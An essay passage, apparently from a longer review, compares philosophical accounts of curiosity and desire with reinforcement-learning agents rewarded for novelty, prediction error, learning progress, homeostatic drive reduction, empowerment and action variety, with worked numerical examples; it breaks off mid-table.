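This is good evidence about what curiosity is for. But the motoric theory accepts that curiosity's function is to produce knowledge, and denies only that the animal represents knowledge as its goal. To conclude from this function that the animal desires knowledge, Nagel also needs to claim that a motivation's normal biological result can be its object. Particular questions pose another problem. Someone who opens a letter to learn an exam result and finds a wedding invitation is very surprised and gains some knowledge, but is still curious about the exam result.

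### The accounts applied to three agents

As in the earlier discussion of rewards, one agent receives a reward for prediction error and another for reaching places it has seldom visited. The third has to find out which of four switches turns on a lamp. It considers all four equally likely and can press any number of them together. Pressing one switch would give it an expected 0.81 bits of information, and pressing two would give it 1 bit, so it presses two. If the lamp lights, it tries one of those two, and if not, it tries one of the others. It then knows the answer, expects to learn nothing from further tests, and stops.

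| Account | What it requires | Prediction-error agent | Visit-count agent | Hypothesis-testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to know | Wanting to come to know something for its own sake | No | No | Yes, if finding out is not just a means |
| Question as content | A motivation directed at a question, which knowing the answer satisfies | No | No | Yes |
| Motoric theory | A graded signal of ignorance, urges to investigate, and reward from learning | Partly | Partly | Partly |
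| Appetite for surprise | Reward for surprise, in a learner whose surprises usually bring knowledge | Yes, where there is little noise | No | It seeks knowledge, but not through surprise |

The hypothesis-testing agent meets most of the requirements of the question-based accounts, because it represents the possible answers and chooses actions by how well they would distinguish between those answers. It also meets Haziza's fairly undemanding standard for representing knowledge, because it detects its own uncertainty and acts to remove it. But if it looks for the right switch only because it receives points for lighting the lamp, it is like the person who counts stairs for a prize.

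A typical prediction-error agent does not seem to pursue the question "What will happen next?" as someone who wanted to know would, even though its world model gives probabilities to the next observation. Its policy does not use these predictions to choose actions, and getting an answer does not end its pursuit. A visit count is even further from a question, because it does not depend on what the agent understands.

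None of the agents fits the motoric theory exactly. A prediction-error agent has a graded signal and may acquire habits of investigating, but its reward comes from the error, not from reducing it. An agent rewarded for learning progress would fit better. The visit-count agent's interest fades gradually, like the rat's, but it would fade at the same rate if the agent learned nothing. The hypothesis-testing agent measures its own ignorance and values what it can learn, but it calculates which test to run and needs no automatic urge to run it.

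Of the three agents, the prediction-error agent fits Nagel's account best, provided that it learns something from most of its surprises. Nagel also describes agents with a second model that predicts where their world model will fail. Because these agents can plan towards a surprise, they are closer to the hypothesis-testing agent, though an expected failure is still not a particular question.

### Building a machine with specific curiosity

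Psychologists call the desire for a particular piece of information specific curiosity, and distinguish it from exploring to relieve boredom. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) argues that rewards for novelty or surprise are a poor way to produce specific curiosity. Such a reward draws the agent back to the situation where it earned the reward, at least until the reward fades. By contrast, a reader who comes across a dark stain on a white wall in a detective story turns the page to find out how the stain got there, rather than rereading the description.

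They call the reader's idea of the missing explanation an inostensible concept, or a known unknown. It consists of familiar ideas, such as fluid and wall, which pick out something the reader has yet to learn. They identify five properties of this kind of curiosity:

1. Directedness towards the missing information. When researchers put up a trivia question beside a lift, with a notice that the answer was in the stairwell, more people used the stairs.
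2. Cessation when satisfied. People who had seen a blurred picture reported less curiosity if they then saw the clear version.
3. Voluntary exposure. People buy mystery novels and puzzles in order to become curious, although unresolved curiosity can be frustrating.
4. Transience. Curiosity ends when something else takes a person's attention. People who had failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to work for the solution immediately afterwards than a day later.
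5. Coherent long-term learning. Curiosity tends to favour things that connect with what the learner already knows.

The research team built an agent with the first three properties. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) describes it more briefly. The agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid and never receives an extrinsic reward. Entering the central square makes it curious and turns one of nine squares near the top into a target. The agent then calculates a temporary value for every square, which is zero at the target and more negative further away. It follows these values straight to the target, and they disappear when it arrives.

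Voluntary exposure comes from a change to the rule for learning lasting values:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - [V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)]$$

Here $V$ is the lasting value, $V_{\text{curious}}$ is the temporary value, $x$ is the current square and $x'$ is the next. The reward $R$ is always zero, and γ discounts later value. The agent adds one hundredth of δ to the lasting value of the square it is leaving. Suppose all lasting values are zero and the central square has a temporary value of −3. Then δ is 3, and the central square's lasting value rises by 0.03. Squares close to the target gain less because their temporary values are closer to zero.

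Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the agent learned to go directly to the central square, where it became curious. The lasting values of the target squares, where its curiosity was satisfied, stayed close to zero, so it developed no lasting preference for them. The method was less reliable in a grid 101 squares wide where the agent no longer returned to a fixed starting point. In one trial it visited the central square only twice, because it got stuck in an area that had gained value while it was heading for an earlier target.

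Ady and colleagues hand-coded the most difficult parts. A separate module determines when the agent is curious and where it should go, and the agent has a perfect map. Although the agent behaves as it might if it had a question, it has none, and nothing it observes at the target answers a question or changes what it knows about the grid.

The hypothesis-testing agent has almost the opposite strengths. It represents the possible answers and learns which one is right, but has no tendency to look for another puzzle afterwards. An agent that combined the two designs would be a much better candidate for specific curiosity than either. Ady and colleagues mention work in this direction, including the Model-Based Active Exploration algorithm, which plans routes to events it predicts will be new.

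### Curiosity about an object

Some curiosity does not seem to be about any particular question. In *Two Kinds of Curiosity*, Dover (2023) describes erotic curiosity, which is directed at an object that matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually. Dover explains it by analogy with love in Plato's *Symposium*. On this view, accounts based on a question and its answer miss what is distinctive about erotic curiosity.

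Whitcomb and Haziza think that curiosity about objects reduces to curiosity about questions. Whitcomb points out that a belief about a chair has a proposition as its content, and that curiosity about the chair could similarly consist in having questions about it. Haziza adds that it would be incoherent to claim to be curious about a game but not about any question to do with it.

This shows that curiosity about an object comes with questions, but not that it consists of them. Suppose someone is fascinated by a new friend and gets an answer to every question they currently have. If their curiosity were only a collection of those questions, it should end. More likely, the answers will lead to new questions, connected to the old ones because they are about the same friend. A defender of the question-based view could describe this as a series of separate curiosities held together by a lasting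 interest, which is roughly how Ady and colleagues explain coherent long-term learning. But then much of the explanation depends on the lasting interest, which is directed at a person.

None of the three agents has an interest of this kind. The visit-count agent may keep returning to one object, but its reward shrinks with every visit, however much is left to discover. The hypothesis-testing agent stops investigating the lamp as soon as it identifies the switch. To stay curious, it would have to come up with new questions about the lamp, and the lamp would have to still matter to it after those questions were answered.

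## Satiation, habituation and boredom compared with hunger and thirst

Satiation is the loss of a want when a need is met, and the want returns later. A person who has just eaten a large lunch wants no more food, but will want some by the evening. Habituation is the weakening of a response to one repeated stimulus. A person who moves into a house beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains, but still jumps when a plate breaks. Boredom is the urge to get away from something that no longer holds attention, such as the second hour of a dull lecture. Hunger and thirst are appetites because they satiate and return. Curiosity rewards fade too, but most of that fading is closer to habituation, so it is not a good reason to call them appetites.

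### Fading without filling up

Suppose a count bonus gives an agent 1 for its first visit to a square and 0.1 for its hundredth. An agent that visits one square a hundred times collects about 18.6. If it visits a hundred different squares once each, it collects 100, and the last square earns the same bonus as the first. The bonus doesn't depend on how much novelty the agent has already had overall. A person whose hunger worked this way would tire of soup after a few bowls but start on the bread as hungry as ever, and then the cheese.

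Once the agent has been everywhere many times, it earns almost nothing and may look full. But it has only run out of new places. If someone opens another wing of the maze, the bonus there is 1 again, whereas a new tray of sandwiches does not usually make people hungry straight after lunch. (They may find room for dessert, so human eating has a little of this pattern too.)

A bonus based on a lifetime visit count also never recovers. If the agent stays away from a familiar square for a million steps, the bonus for its next visit is still just under 0.1. By contrast, Nagel describes experiments in which rats that had just explored one arm of a maze strongly preferred the other arm next. The novelty of the place seems to matter more than the novelty of turning the other way, because the preference weakens when both arms soon lead to the same spot. Returning to neglected places is useful for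 a foraging animal, since food is more likely to have appeared there during a long absence. A count doesn't record when visits happened, but a bonus that grew with the time since the last visit could reproduce this behavior.

The episodic part of Never Give Up's reward returns at the start of each game, because the agent's memory empties then. It returns in full regardless of how long the previous game lasted or how much the agent explored in it, whereas hunger normally returns because the body has used up food.

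### Boredom as a lack of progress

Schmidhuber's work defines boredom in a way that a machine can compute. A situation is boring when the agent is making no progress in learning from it. Nagel illustrates this with a television showing white noise and a room that is always dark. The noise is boring because it has no pattern to learn, and the dark room is boring because the agent learns its only pattern at once. An agent rewarded for prediction error loses interest in the dark room but not in the noise.

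This kind of boredom is weaker than the human kind. Suppose an agent has come to expect a reward of 0.1 per step for learning about a room, and then its progress stops. Ignoring future rewards, its learning signal is −0.1 at first, so it becomes less likely to repeat the actions that kept it there. The signal shrinks towards zero as the agent's expectation falls. If the door is locked, the agent eventually expects no reward and the signal disappears, whereas a person in the same room would probably become more and more bored.

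A designer could add a penalty that grows for as long as the agent learns nothing. This would push the agent out of the room instead of merely failing to keep it there. Like hunger, the penalty would build up until something relieved it.

### Reward as movement towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build this cycle of need and relief into the definition of reward. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and water close to their ideal levels, or set points. In their model, the body's state at time $t$ is a list of such variables, $H_t$. The drive, $D$, measures how far they are from their set points, $h_i^*$, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

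$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The numbers $m$ and $n$ determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and water as the only variable, the drive is the square of the shortage. An animal that is three units short of water therefore has a drive of 9. If each drink supplies one unit, the rewards are as follows:

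| Drink | Distance from set point afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 (too much water) | 1 | −1 |

Each drink is worth less than the one before, and the fourth is a punishment. Once the animal has lost another three units, the next drink is worth 5 again. The decline from 5 to 3 to 1 depends on $n$ being larger than $m$. If the drive were the distance from the set point, each of the first three drinks would be worth 1.

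Needs also interact. If the animal is also three units short of food, its first drink is worth only about 2.9, because most of the remaining drive comes from hunger. Keramati and Gutkin count this interaction as a success of the model because hunger, for example, does suppress sexual behaviour. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the appetite for salt.

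An agent with this reward cannot increase its total reward by making itself thirsty and then drinking. Losing three units of water gives it a reward of −9, and drinking them back gives +9. If the second reward comes one step later and each step of delay multiplies reward by 0.9, it is worth only 8.1 at the start, so the agent loses 0.9 overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, when later rewards count for less, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time. With episodic novelty, by contrast, the agent loses no reward when its memory empties, so if it also valued rewards from later games, it could gain by restarting whenever the current game became familiar.

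Learning progress is the curiosity reward that most resembles drinking. If prediction error corresponds to thirst and zero error to the set point, the reward is the reduction in distance from the set point, as it is for drinking. A prediction-error reward instead rewards the distance itself, as if an animal found thirst rewarding and drinking ended the reward.

The resemblance is incomplete. Bodies lose water all the time, but a world model's errors return only if it forgets something or the environment changes. An agent rewarded for learning progress is also not penalized for entering an unfamiliar room, because learning progress compares old and new predictions of the same observation. Keramati and Gutkin's model, by contrast, penalizes becoming thirsty.

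### Set points for more than food and water

Haas's quotation that an animal's rewards "must be intrinsic" comes from Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?*. They contrast a game-playing program, which receives its score through a dedicated channel, with an animal tasting an apple. The taste is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They propose that much of this worth is progress towards set points, and that people acquire new set points for money, status and other goals. As evidence, they cite taxi drivers who tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful.

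Rewards for curiosity and control can speed up learning, but in most published work they supplement a reward from outside the agent, so they only partly explain where reward comes from.

Older theories that based all motivation on reducing bodily needs lost favour partly because animals seek things they do not need. They keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin suggest instead that the animal estimates from taste how much a mouthful will reduce its need, and that saccharin's sweetness misleads it.

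They support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water. The animals quickly took to a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not to one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, because tasting the water made pecking rewarding. The total amount of water, by either route, determined when they stopped, because absorbing it ended their thirst.

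A curious agent can also be rewarded without becoming satiated. If engineers froze the world model of a prediction-error agent but let its policy keep learning, the same unexpected sight would earn the same reward every time, much as drinking would keep rewarding an animal that could taste water but never absorb it.

### Exploring on an empty stomach

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull explained motivated behaviour as an attempt to reduce bodily needs. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity in the 1960s, called its apparent independence from other needs "rather embarrassing" for such theories. He noted that animals begin to explore and play too early in life to have learned that exploring leads to food.

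Nagel describes a 1950 experiment in which Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that they had to work in the right order. The monkeys could see that it contained no food, but they kept at it until they could solve it accurately. Their learning curve looked like that of animals working for food or water.

Rats that have just eaten will still explore a maze, and rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will cross an electrified floor to reach somewhere new. Hungry rats explored their fresh bedding before eating, so even strong hunger does not always come first. This is hard to reconcile with adding novelty to Keramati and Gutkin's model as one more bodily variable, because a large shortage of food should make everything else worth less. However, checking a changed cage for danger may itself be an urgent need, and the rats explored only for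 a while before they ate.

The octopus study separates curiosity from hunger better because it measured both. Octopuses approached everything researchers dropped into their tanks, whether shellfish or plastic toys of about the same size. Hungry octopuses handled the food more than fed ones did, but they didn't handle the toys more. After the first touches, the octopuses ate or ignored the food but kept paying attention to the toys. In a related study, most of the octopuses passed toys from arm to arm or towed them across the surface of the water.

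These experiments show that curiosity is not a form of hunger for food, but not whether it has a similar cycle of its own. To find out, researchers could compare rats that had spent a day in a bare cage with rats that had spent it exploring. If curiosity is an appetite, the rats from the bare cage should be keener to explore a new maze and become less keen after enough novelty of any kind.

A similar comparison could clarify why monkeys lose interest in a puzzle. Harlow's title refers to "satiation of response", but a weaker response to one puzzle could also be habituation. If the monkeys eagerly took up a different puzzle, habituation would be the better description. An agent with a count bonus would behave the same way, because the second puzzle would start with a count of zero.

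Curiosity does resemble hunger in how people weigh it against other things. Nagel reports a study in which people saw a magic trick, a trivia question or, when hungry, a picture of a snack. They would risk an electric shock to learn the answer or win the food, and they accepted a greater risk when their curiosity or craving was stronger. Both kinds of decision involved the same reward areas of the brain. This suggests that the brain can weigh answers against food and pain, though it can also weigh a motivation that doesn't build up and subside as hunger does.

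### Whether hunger is a desire

In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin separates desires from basic drives because they influence action differently. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for a food it has only eaten when nearly full. If hunger were a desire for food, making the rat hungry should immediately make it press more. But according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, hunger affects such learned actions only if the animal has already learned what the food is worth when it is hungry, a process psychologists call incentive learning. Butlin concludes that hunger acts less directly than a desire, by changing what the animal finds rewarding.

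Salt may be a counterexample. Rats that had only ever found an extremely salty liquid disgusting were attracted to the signal for it as soon as their bodies lacked salt, before they had tasted it in that condition. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* presents the two findings as an apparent contradiction. They may be compatible, because approaching a signal is a simpler response than pressing a lever to get something. If so, Butlin's conclusion depends on treating learned actions, rather than attraction, as the mark of desire.

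Matthen counts hunger as a desire because it gives an animal a motive to eat without help from any other desire. A hungry dog eats what is in its bowl unless something distracts it or it has learned to wait for a command. Matthen rejects Schroeder's view that hunger is a passing desire derived from the hypothalamus's more basic desire for a stable energy level. Rats seem to learn from the food itself, but on Schroeder's theory only satisfying a basic desire is rewarding, so a rat's reward would come some time after the meal, when its energy level is stable again.

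A bonus works much like hunger as Butlin describes it. Suppose engineers train an agent with a weight of 0.1 on its bonus and then raise the weight to 1. If the weight is not an input to the policy, the agent's next move will not change. The agent will explore more only after it has collected some of the larger rewards, just as the rat presses more only after eating the food while hungry. Never Give Up can change its behaviour as soon as it switches to a policy with a different weight, but it has already trained with all 32 weights, like a rat that has eaten the same food at 32 levels of hunger.

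On Butlin's view, the counterpart of the rat's desire for food would be something the agent learns from the bonus, such as a preference for unopened doors. Matthen holds that hunger motivates eating directly, so its counterpart would have to motivate the agent's moves directly. A formula that only adjusts the policy after each move does not do this. A signal of current novelty that the policy received and acted on would be a better candidate.

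### How far "appetite" fits

Hunger does not simply follow need, so it would be unfair to require a bonus to do so. Matthen points out that people get hungry at their usual mealtimes and that animals curl up before they are cold. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had begun to correct for the cooling that alcohol causes.

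Episodic novelty is more like an appetite than it first seems. It returns at the start of each game, a little like hunger at noon, and this is similarly useful because the keys and doors are back in place and the agent has a reason to search the rooms again. The main difference is that a mealtime appetite subsides after enough food of almost any kind, while episodic novelty subsides only room by room. Lifetime counts produce neither satiation nor recovery, so "appetite" describes them poorly.

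An agent without an appetite might still have a desire. Matthen imagines a creature that is always hungry and eats as constantly as it breathes. Eating never reduces its hunger, but hunger still makes it eat. An agent could likewise want novelty without ever getting enough of it.

It would be fairly easy to build an agent with a real appetite for novelty. Its designer could choose a set point, say three new rooms an hour, and reward the agent for getting closer to it. After the third room, the agent would get no reward for entering another until the next hour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it would therefore stop with most of the first level's 24 rooms unexplored, which is a good reason for designers to prefer a novelty bonus without a set point.

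## Empowerment as a reward for control over the future

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Rewards for novelty and learning progress run out as an agent gets to know its surroundings, but a reward for empowerment can last, because an agent that knows a room perfectly may still be able to do as much there as before.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a single quantity that would be worth increasing for any animal or robot, whatever its task. Money, high status in a group of chimpanzees and a large choice of moves in the board game Othello all let their owner do many different things later. Their definition is

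$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;O \mid s)$$

where $s$ is the agent's current situation. The rest of the formula has four parts:

- $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, which the agent fixes in advance. The number $n$ is the horizon.
- $O$ is what the agent's sensors register after the last action. Effects that it cannot sense do not count.
- $I$ is mutual information, or how much the observation reveals about the actions.
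- The maximum runs over $p(a)$, which stands for every possible way of choosing among the sequences at random. Empowerment is the mutual information under the best of them.

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, which is the most information a sender can get through it to a receiver. Here the agent is both sender and receiver, and the world is the channel.

### Five moves on a grid

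Suppose an agent on a large grid can step up, down, left or right, or stay put, and can sense which square it is on. If there is no noise, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach. With a horizon of one step, this gives:

| Position | Squares within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |
| In a locked cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 |

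In the corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put. An agent that chose all five actions equally often would stay where it was three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. Mutual information is highest when the agent reaches each of the three squares equally often. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a reason for using this maximum, which is that equal action probabilities are misleading when many actions do the same thing. If 99 of an agent's 100 buttons do nothing and the last one opens a door, pressing them all equally often gives 0.08 bits, but the agent's empowerment is 1 bit.

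Noise lowers empowerment because the action no longer fully determines the outcome, and the uncertainty that remains once the action is known reduces the mutual information between them. Suppose the floor is slippery, and the agent sometimes makes one of the five moves at random instead of the one it chose. If this happens one time in ten, its empowerment in the open falls from 2.32 bits to 1.76. If it happens half the time, empowerment falls to 0.55 bits, and if it always happens, to zero. In all of these cases, an agent that chooses its moves equally often is equally likely to end up on any of the five squares, but its choice has less influence on which one as the noise increases.

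### Two televisions

A television showing static traps an agent that seeks prediction error, but it adds nothing to empowerment. If the screen has 100 random pixels, each frame adds 100 bits both to the entropy of the observation and to the entropy that remains once the action is known, and the two cancel. In Burda and colleagues' maze, where the agent could switch the television to a random channel, the television would add at most 1 bit, because the agent controls whether the channel changes but not which one comes up.

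Suppose instead that the remote control has 32 buttons, each of which brings up a different still picture. If the agent can press a button and take a step at the same time, there are 5 × 32 = 160 possible outcomes in an open field, and its empowerment rises by 5 bits to 7.32. If it has to choose between pressing and stepping, there are 36 outcomes and the remote adds 2.85 bits. In a locked cell, the remote alone gives 5 bits, more than twice the empowerment of an agent in an open field without one.

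This control is trivial, since the pictures affect nothing else, but it counts in full toward empowerment because the measure doesn't depend on what observations mean. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that lives in the dark but can produce a flash of light and see it. Evolution that selected for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful.

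### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon makes the locked cell less attractive. On an open grid, an agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ squares in $n$ steps, so its empowerment is 4.64 bits for three steps and 5.36 for four. The cell with the remote stays at 5 bits, because only the last picture counts. An agent that looks four steps ahead should therefore prefer the field. But with 1,024 pictures to choose from, it would prefer the cell until its horizon reached 23 steps.

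Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of each square in a 100-square maze at different horizons. With one step, empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to each square. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the squares with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average route to the rest of the maze. The agent could pick out central places without a map of the whole maze, although something just beyond its horizon could always make that choice wrong.

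Looking too far ahead is also a problem. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also called *Empowerment*, point out that with a horizon of 100 steps the agent could reach every square from every other, so empowerment would be about 6.64 bits everywhere and the agent would have no reason to prefer one place to another. A sensor that recorded every past action would have a similar effect, since every sequence would count as a different outcome. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent with unlimited power and knowledge sees no structure in the world.

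### Estimating empowerment with neural networks

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the usual method for finding the maximum, starts by giving every sequence of actions the same probability. It then raises the probability of sequences whose results stand out from the average, lowers the others, and repeats this until the answer converges. With five actions and ten steps, it must evaluate almost 9.8 million sequences for every situation.

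Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided listing the sequences by using two neural networks:

1. The source proposes a sequence of actions.
2. The agent carries out the sequence and records the state it ends up in.
3. The decoder receives the first and last states and guesses the actions in between.
4. Training improves the decoder's guesses and shifts the source towards varied sequences that the decoder can identify.

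The decoder does much the same job as the inverse model in Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module, but here its success provides the estimate:

$$I(A;O) \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a \mid s, s')]$$

The last term is the average logarithm of the probability, $q$, that the decoder gives to the actions the agent actually took. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between two buttons that reliably turn on different lights, so its true empowerment is 1 bit. If the decoder always gives the button that was pressed a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. The estimate reaches 1 bit only if the decoder is perfect, so a poor decoder makes the agent look less empowered than it is.

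Another network learns to estimate empowerment from the current state alone, and the agent can use this estimate as a reward. On problems small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, Mohamed and Rezende found that agents using the estimate behaved like agents using the exact value. They then applied the method to agents that saw only pixels.

Robots pose an extra difficulty because their positions and forces vary continuously. A real number can hold unlimited information, so without noise a robot's empowerment could be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this by adding noise to the sensors and treating actions as small nudges whose effects are proportional to their size. The calculated empowerment then depends partly on how much noise the researchers add.

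### Learning distinguishable skills

Skill discovery applies mutual information to whole patterns of behaviour. At the start of each episode, the agent typically draws a skill number, $z$, at random and keeps it until the end. A network called the discriminator then tries to work out the number from the states the agent visits. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) gives the usual reward, which in bits is

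$$r_{\text{int}} = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the right skill and $p$ is the probability of drawing it. With 32 equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the discriminator is only guessing and 5 bits if it is certain of the right answer. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) used a reward of this kind to train simulated robots, which learned to run and jump without any reward for doing so.

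*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) instead rewards a skill when the next state it produces is easy to predict but different from the states other skills produce. Because the results are predictable, a robot that is later given a task can plan by simulating different sequences of skills and choosing one that completes the task, as *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains.

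Trivial control is a problem here too. *Diversity is All You Need* acknowledges that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. A robot could in principle earn the full 5 bits by standing still in 32 slightly different ways. The reward also discourages exploration. According to *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020), it is highest in familiar states where the skills are easy to tell apart, and the agent gets no reward for reaching new states, so the skills cover little of the environment. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) gives an example of two sets of skills that have equal mutual information even though one explores a maze better.

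### What empowerment has made agents do

In their first demonstrations, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment but did not use it to choose an agent's actions. On an open grid with a horizon of five steps, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box. If the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now affect the box's position as well as its own. If the box could not be moved, it blocked some routes, and empowerment near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. Letting the agent see the box therefore raised its empowerment without enabling it to change anything more in the world.

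Later agents moved towards states with high empowerment. In a standard test, a pole hinged to the top of a cart falls over unless the cart keeps moving to correct it. Like earlier researchers, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) found in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that an agent seeking empowerment keeps the pole close to upright, even without a reward for balancing. A small push can tip an upright pole in either direction, so the agent's choices make the most difference there.

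Salge and colleagues describe a simulation in which each agent could sense only the density of other agents in each direction. When an evolutionary process selected agents for their own empowerment, the agents gathered into structures. A lone agent had nothing to sense, and an agent in a tight crowd could not move.

Rewarding empowerment can also keep an agent from exploring. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested agents on a grid with deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent seeking information gain discovered the most, but it kept trying to predict the ice and often slid into the lava. The agent seeking empowerment stayed at its starting point and so never died. It probably stayed there because its world model began by treating all outcomes as equally probable, which made places it had not tried seem as uncontrollable as ice. An agent rewarded for the sum of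 information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

This makes empowerment a poor substitute for curiosity. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with high empowerment has no reason to look further, even if it knows little about the rest of its environment. They regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity rewards.

### Having control and using it

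Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Salge and colleagues begin their review with a similar case, asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no wine to open. Likewise, an agent standing in the open has 2.32 bits of empowerment even if it stays there forever. The random choice of actions that gives the maximum is used only to score the situation, and the agent does not have to follow it.

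Some researchers use a different quantity, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's actual policy. It is zero for an agent that never moves. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use it in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a study of AI assistants and bystanders. They give the example of two agents in locked rooms, where only one agent has a key, and say that the agent with the key has more effective empowerment even if it chooses not to leave. This example fits the maximum mutual information better, because if the agent's policy rules out using the key, its actions carry no information about the world outside.

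If a reward for empowerment does give an agent a desire, it is therefore a desire to be able to affect things. Such an agent resembles a miser, who wants to have money but not to spend it. Exercising control can even reduce it, as when an agent goes through a one-way door from a junction into a dead end. The agent with the pole does act constantly, but only to stay where it has the most control.

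We could test whether an agent wants to exercise control or only to have it by putting the agent in a room with the 32-picture remote, where its empowerment stays the same whatever it presses. It should press the buttons if it wants to exercise control, but would have no reason to if it wants only to have it. An agent trained by skill discovery might well press them, because its reward depends on what it has done.

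People who want control usually want it over something in particular, such as their working hours. An empowerment reward favours no particular outcome, and it depends heavily on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues recommend keeping options open "everything else being equal", as a rule for creatures that do not yet know what they will need. An agent with no other reward will never need anything, so it seeks options it has no use for. This can reasonably be called a desire for control if "control" means the ability to produce perceptible differences, but that definition leaves out much of what people usually want control for.

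### Rewarding variety in what an agent does

The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose as a theory of behaviour, rewards agents for using their freedom. It says that an agent should go through as wide a variety of actions and states as possible over the long term. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

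The first entropy is high when the agent's action, $A$, is hard to predict, and the second is high when the next state, $S'$, is hard to predict even given the action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ discounts later steps. In many of the experiments β is zero, so only variety in the agent's actions counts.

Acting at random all the time would not maximize this value, because an agent that starves can only stay where it is, which leaves its entropy at zero forever. The agent therefore heads straight for food when its energy is low and wanders when it has plenty. In a building with four rooms, it visited all of them, while an agent seeking empowerment with a horizon of five steps went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart and pole, the first agent swung the pole from side to side.

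Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared empowerment with the maximum occupancy principle on a five-by-five grid with food in opposite corners. An agent could see whether a corner had food only when it was in that corner. The occupancy agent travelled between the corners 13.3 times per thousand steps, while the empowerment agent settled around one of them. But the corners are eight steps apart, and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, while the occupancy agent effectively looked about 100. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward itself. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote considered that a ten-step horizon would take too much computation.

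*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review by supporters of the occupancy principle, explains why empowerment is hard to compute. The entropy of a long path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, so an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. Mutual information does not add up this way, so empowerment needs a fixed horizon and a separate calculation for each state. The review suggests that a negative β would roughly imitate empowerment by making predictable results worth more than unpredictable ones.

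It also pairs several theories with a situation that would trap an agent. A noisy television would trap an agent that seeks information gain, at least while the agent does not know there is nothing to learn. A giant roulette table with countless possible bets, which a gambler would never leave, would trap an agent that follows the occupancy principle. The review lists no trap for empowerment, but the remote control would be one.

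The two televisions help to separate these rewards. Suppose an agent has an accurate world model and can press a button while moving. The table shows what each arrangement adds per step, in bits, with a one-step horizon for empowerment and β set to zero for the occupancy principle:

| Arrangement | Surprisal | Empowerment | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
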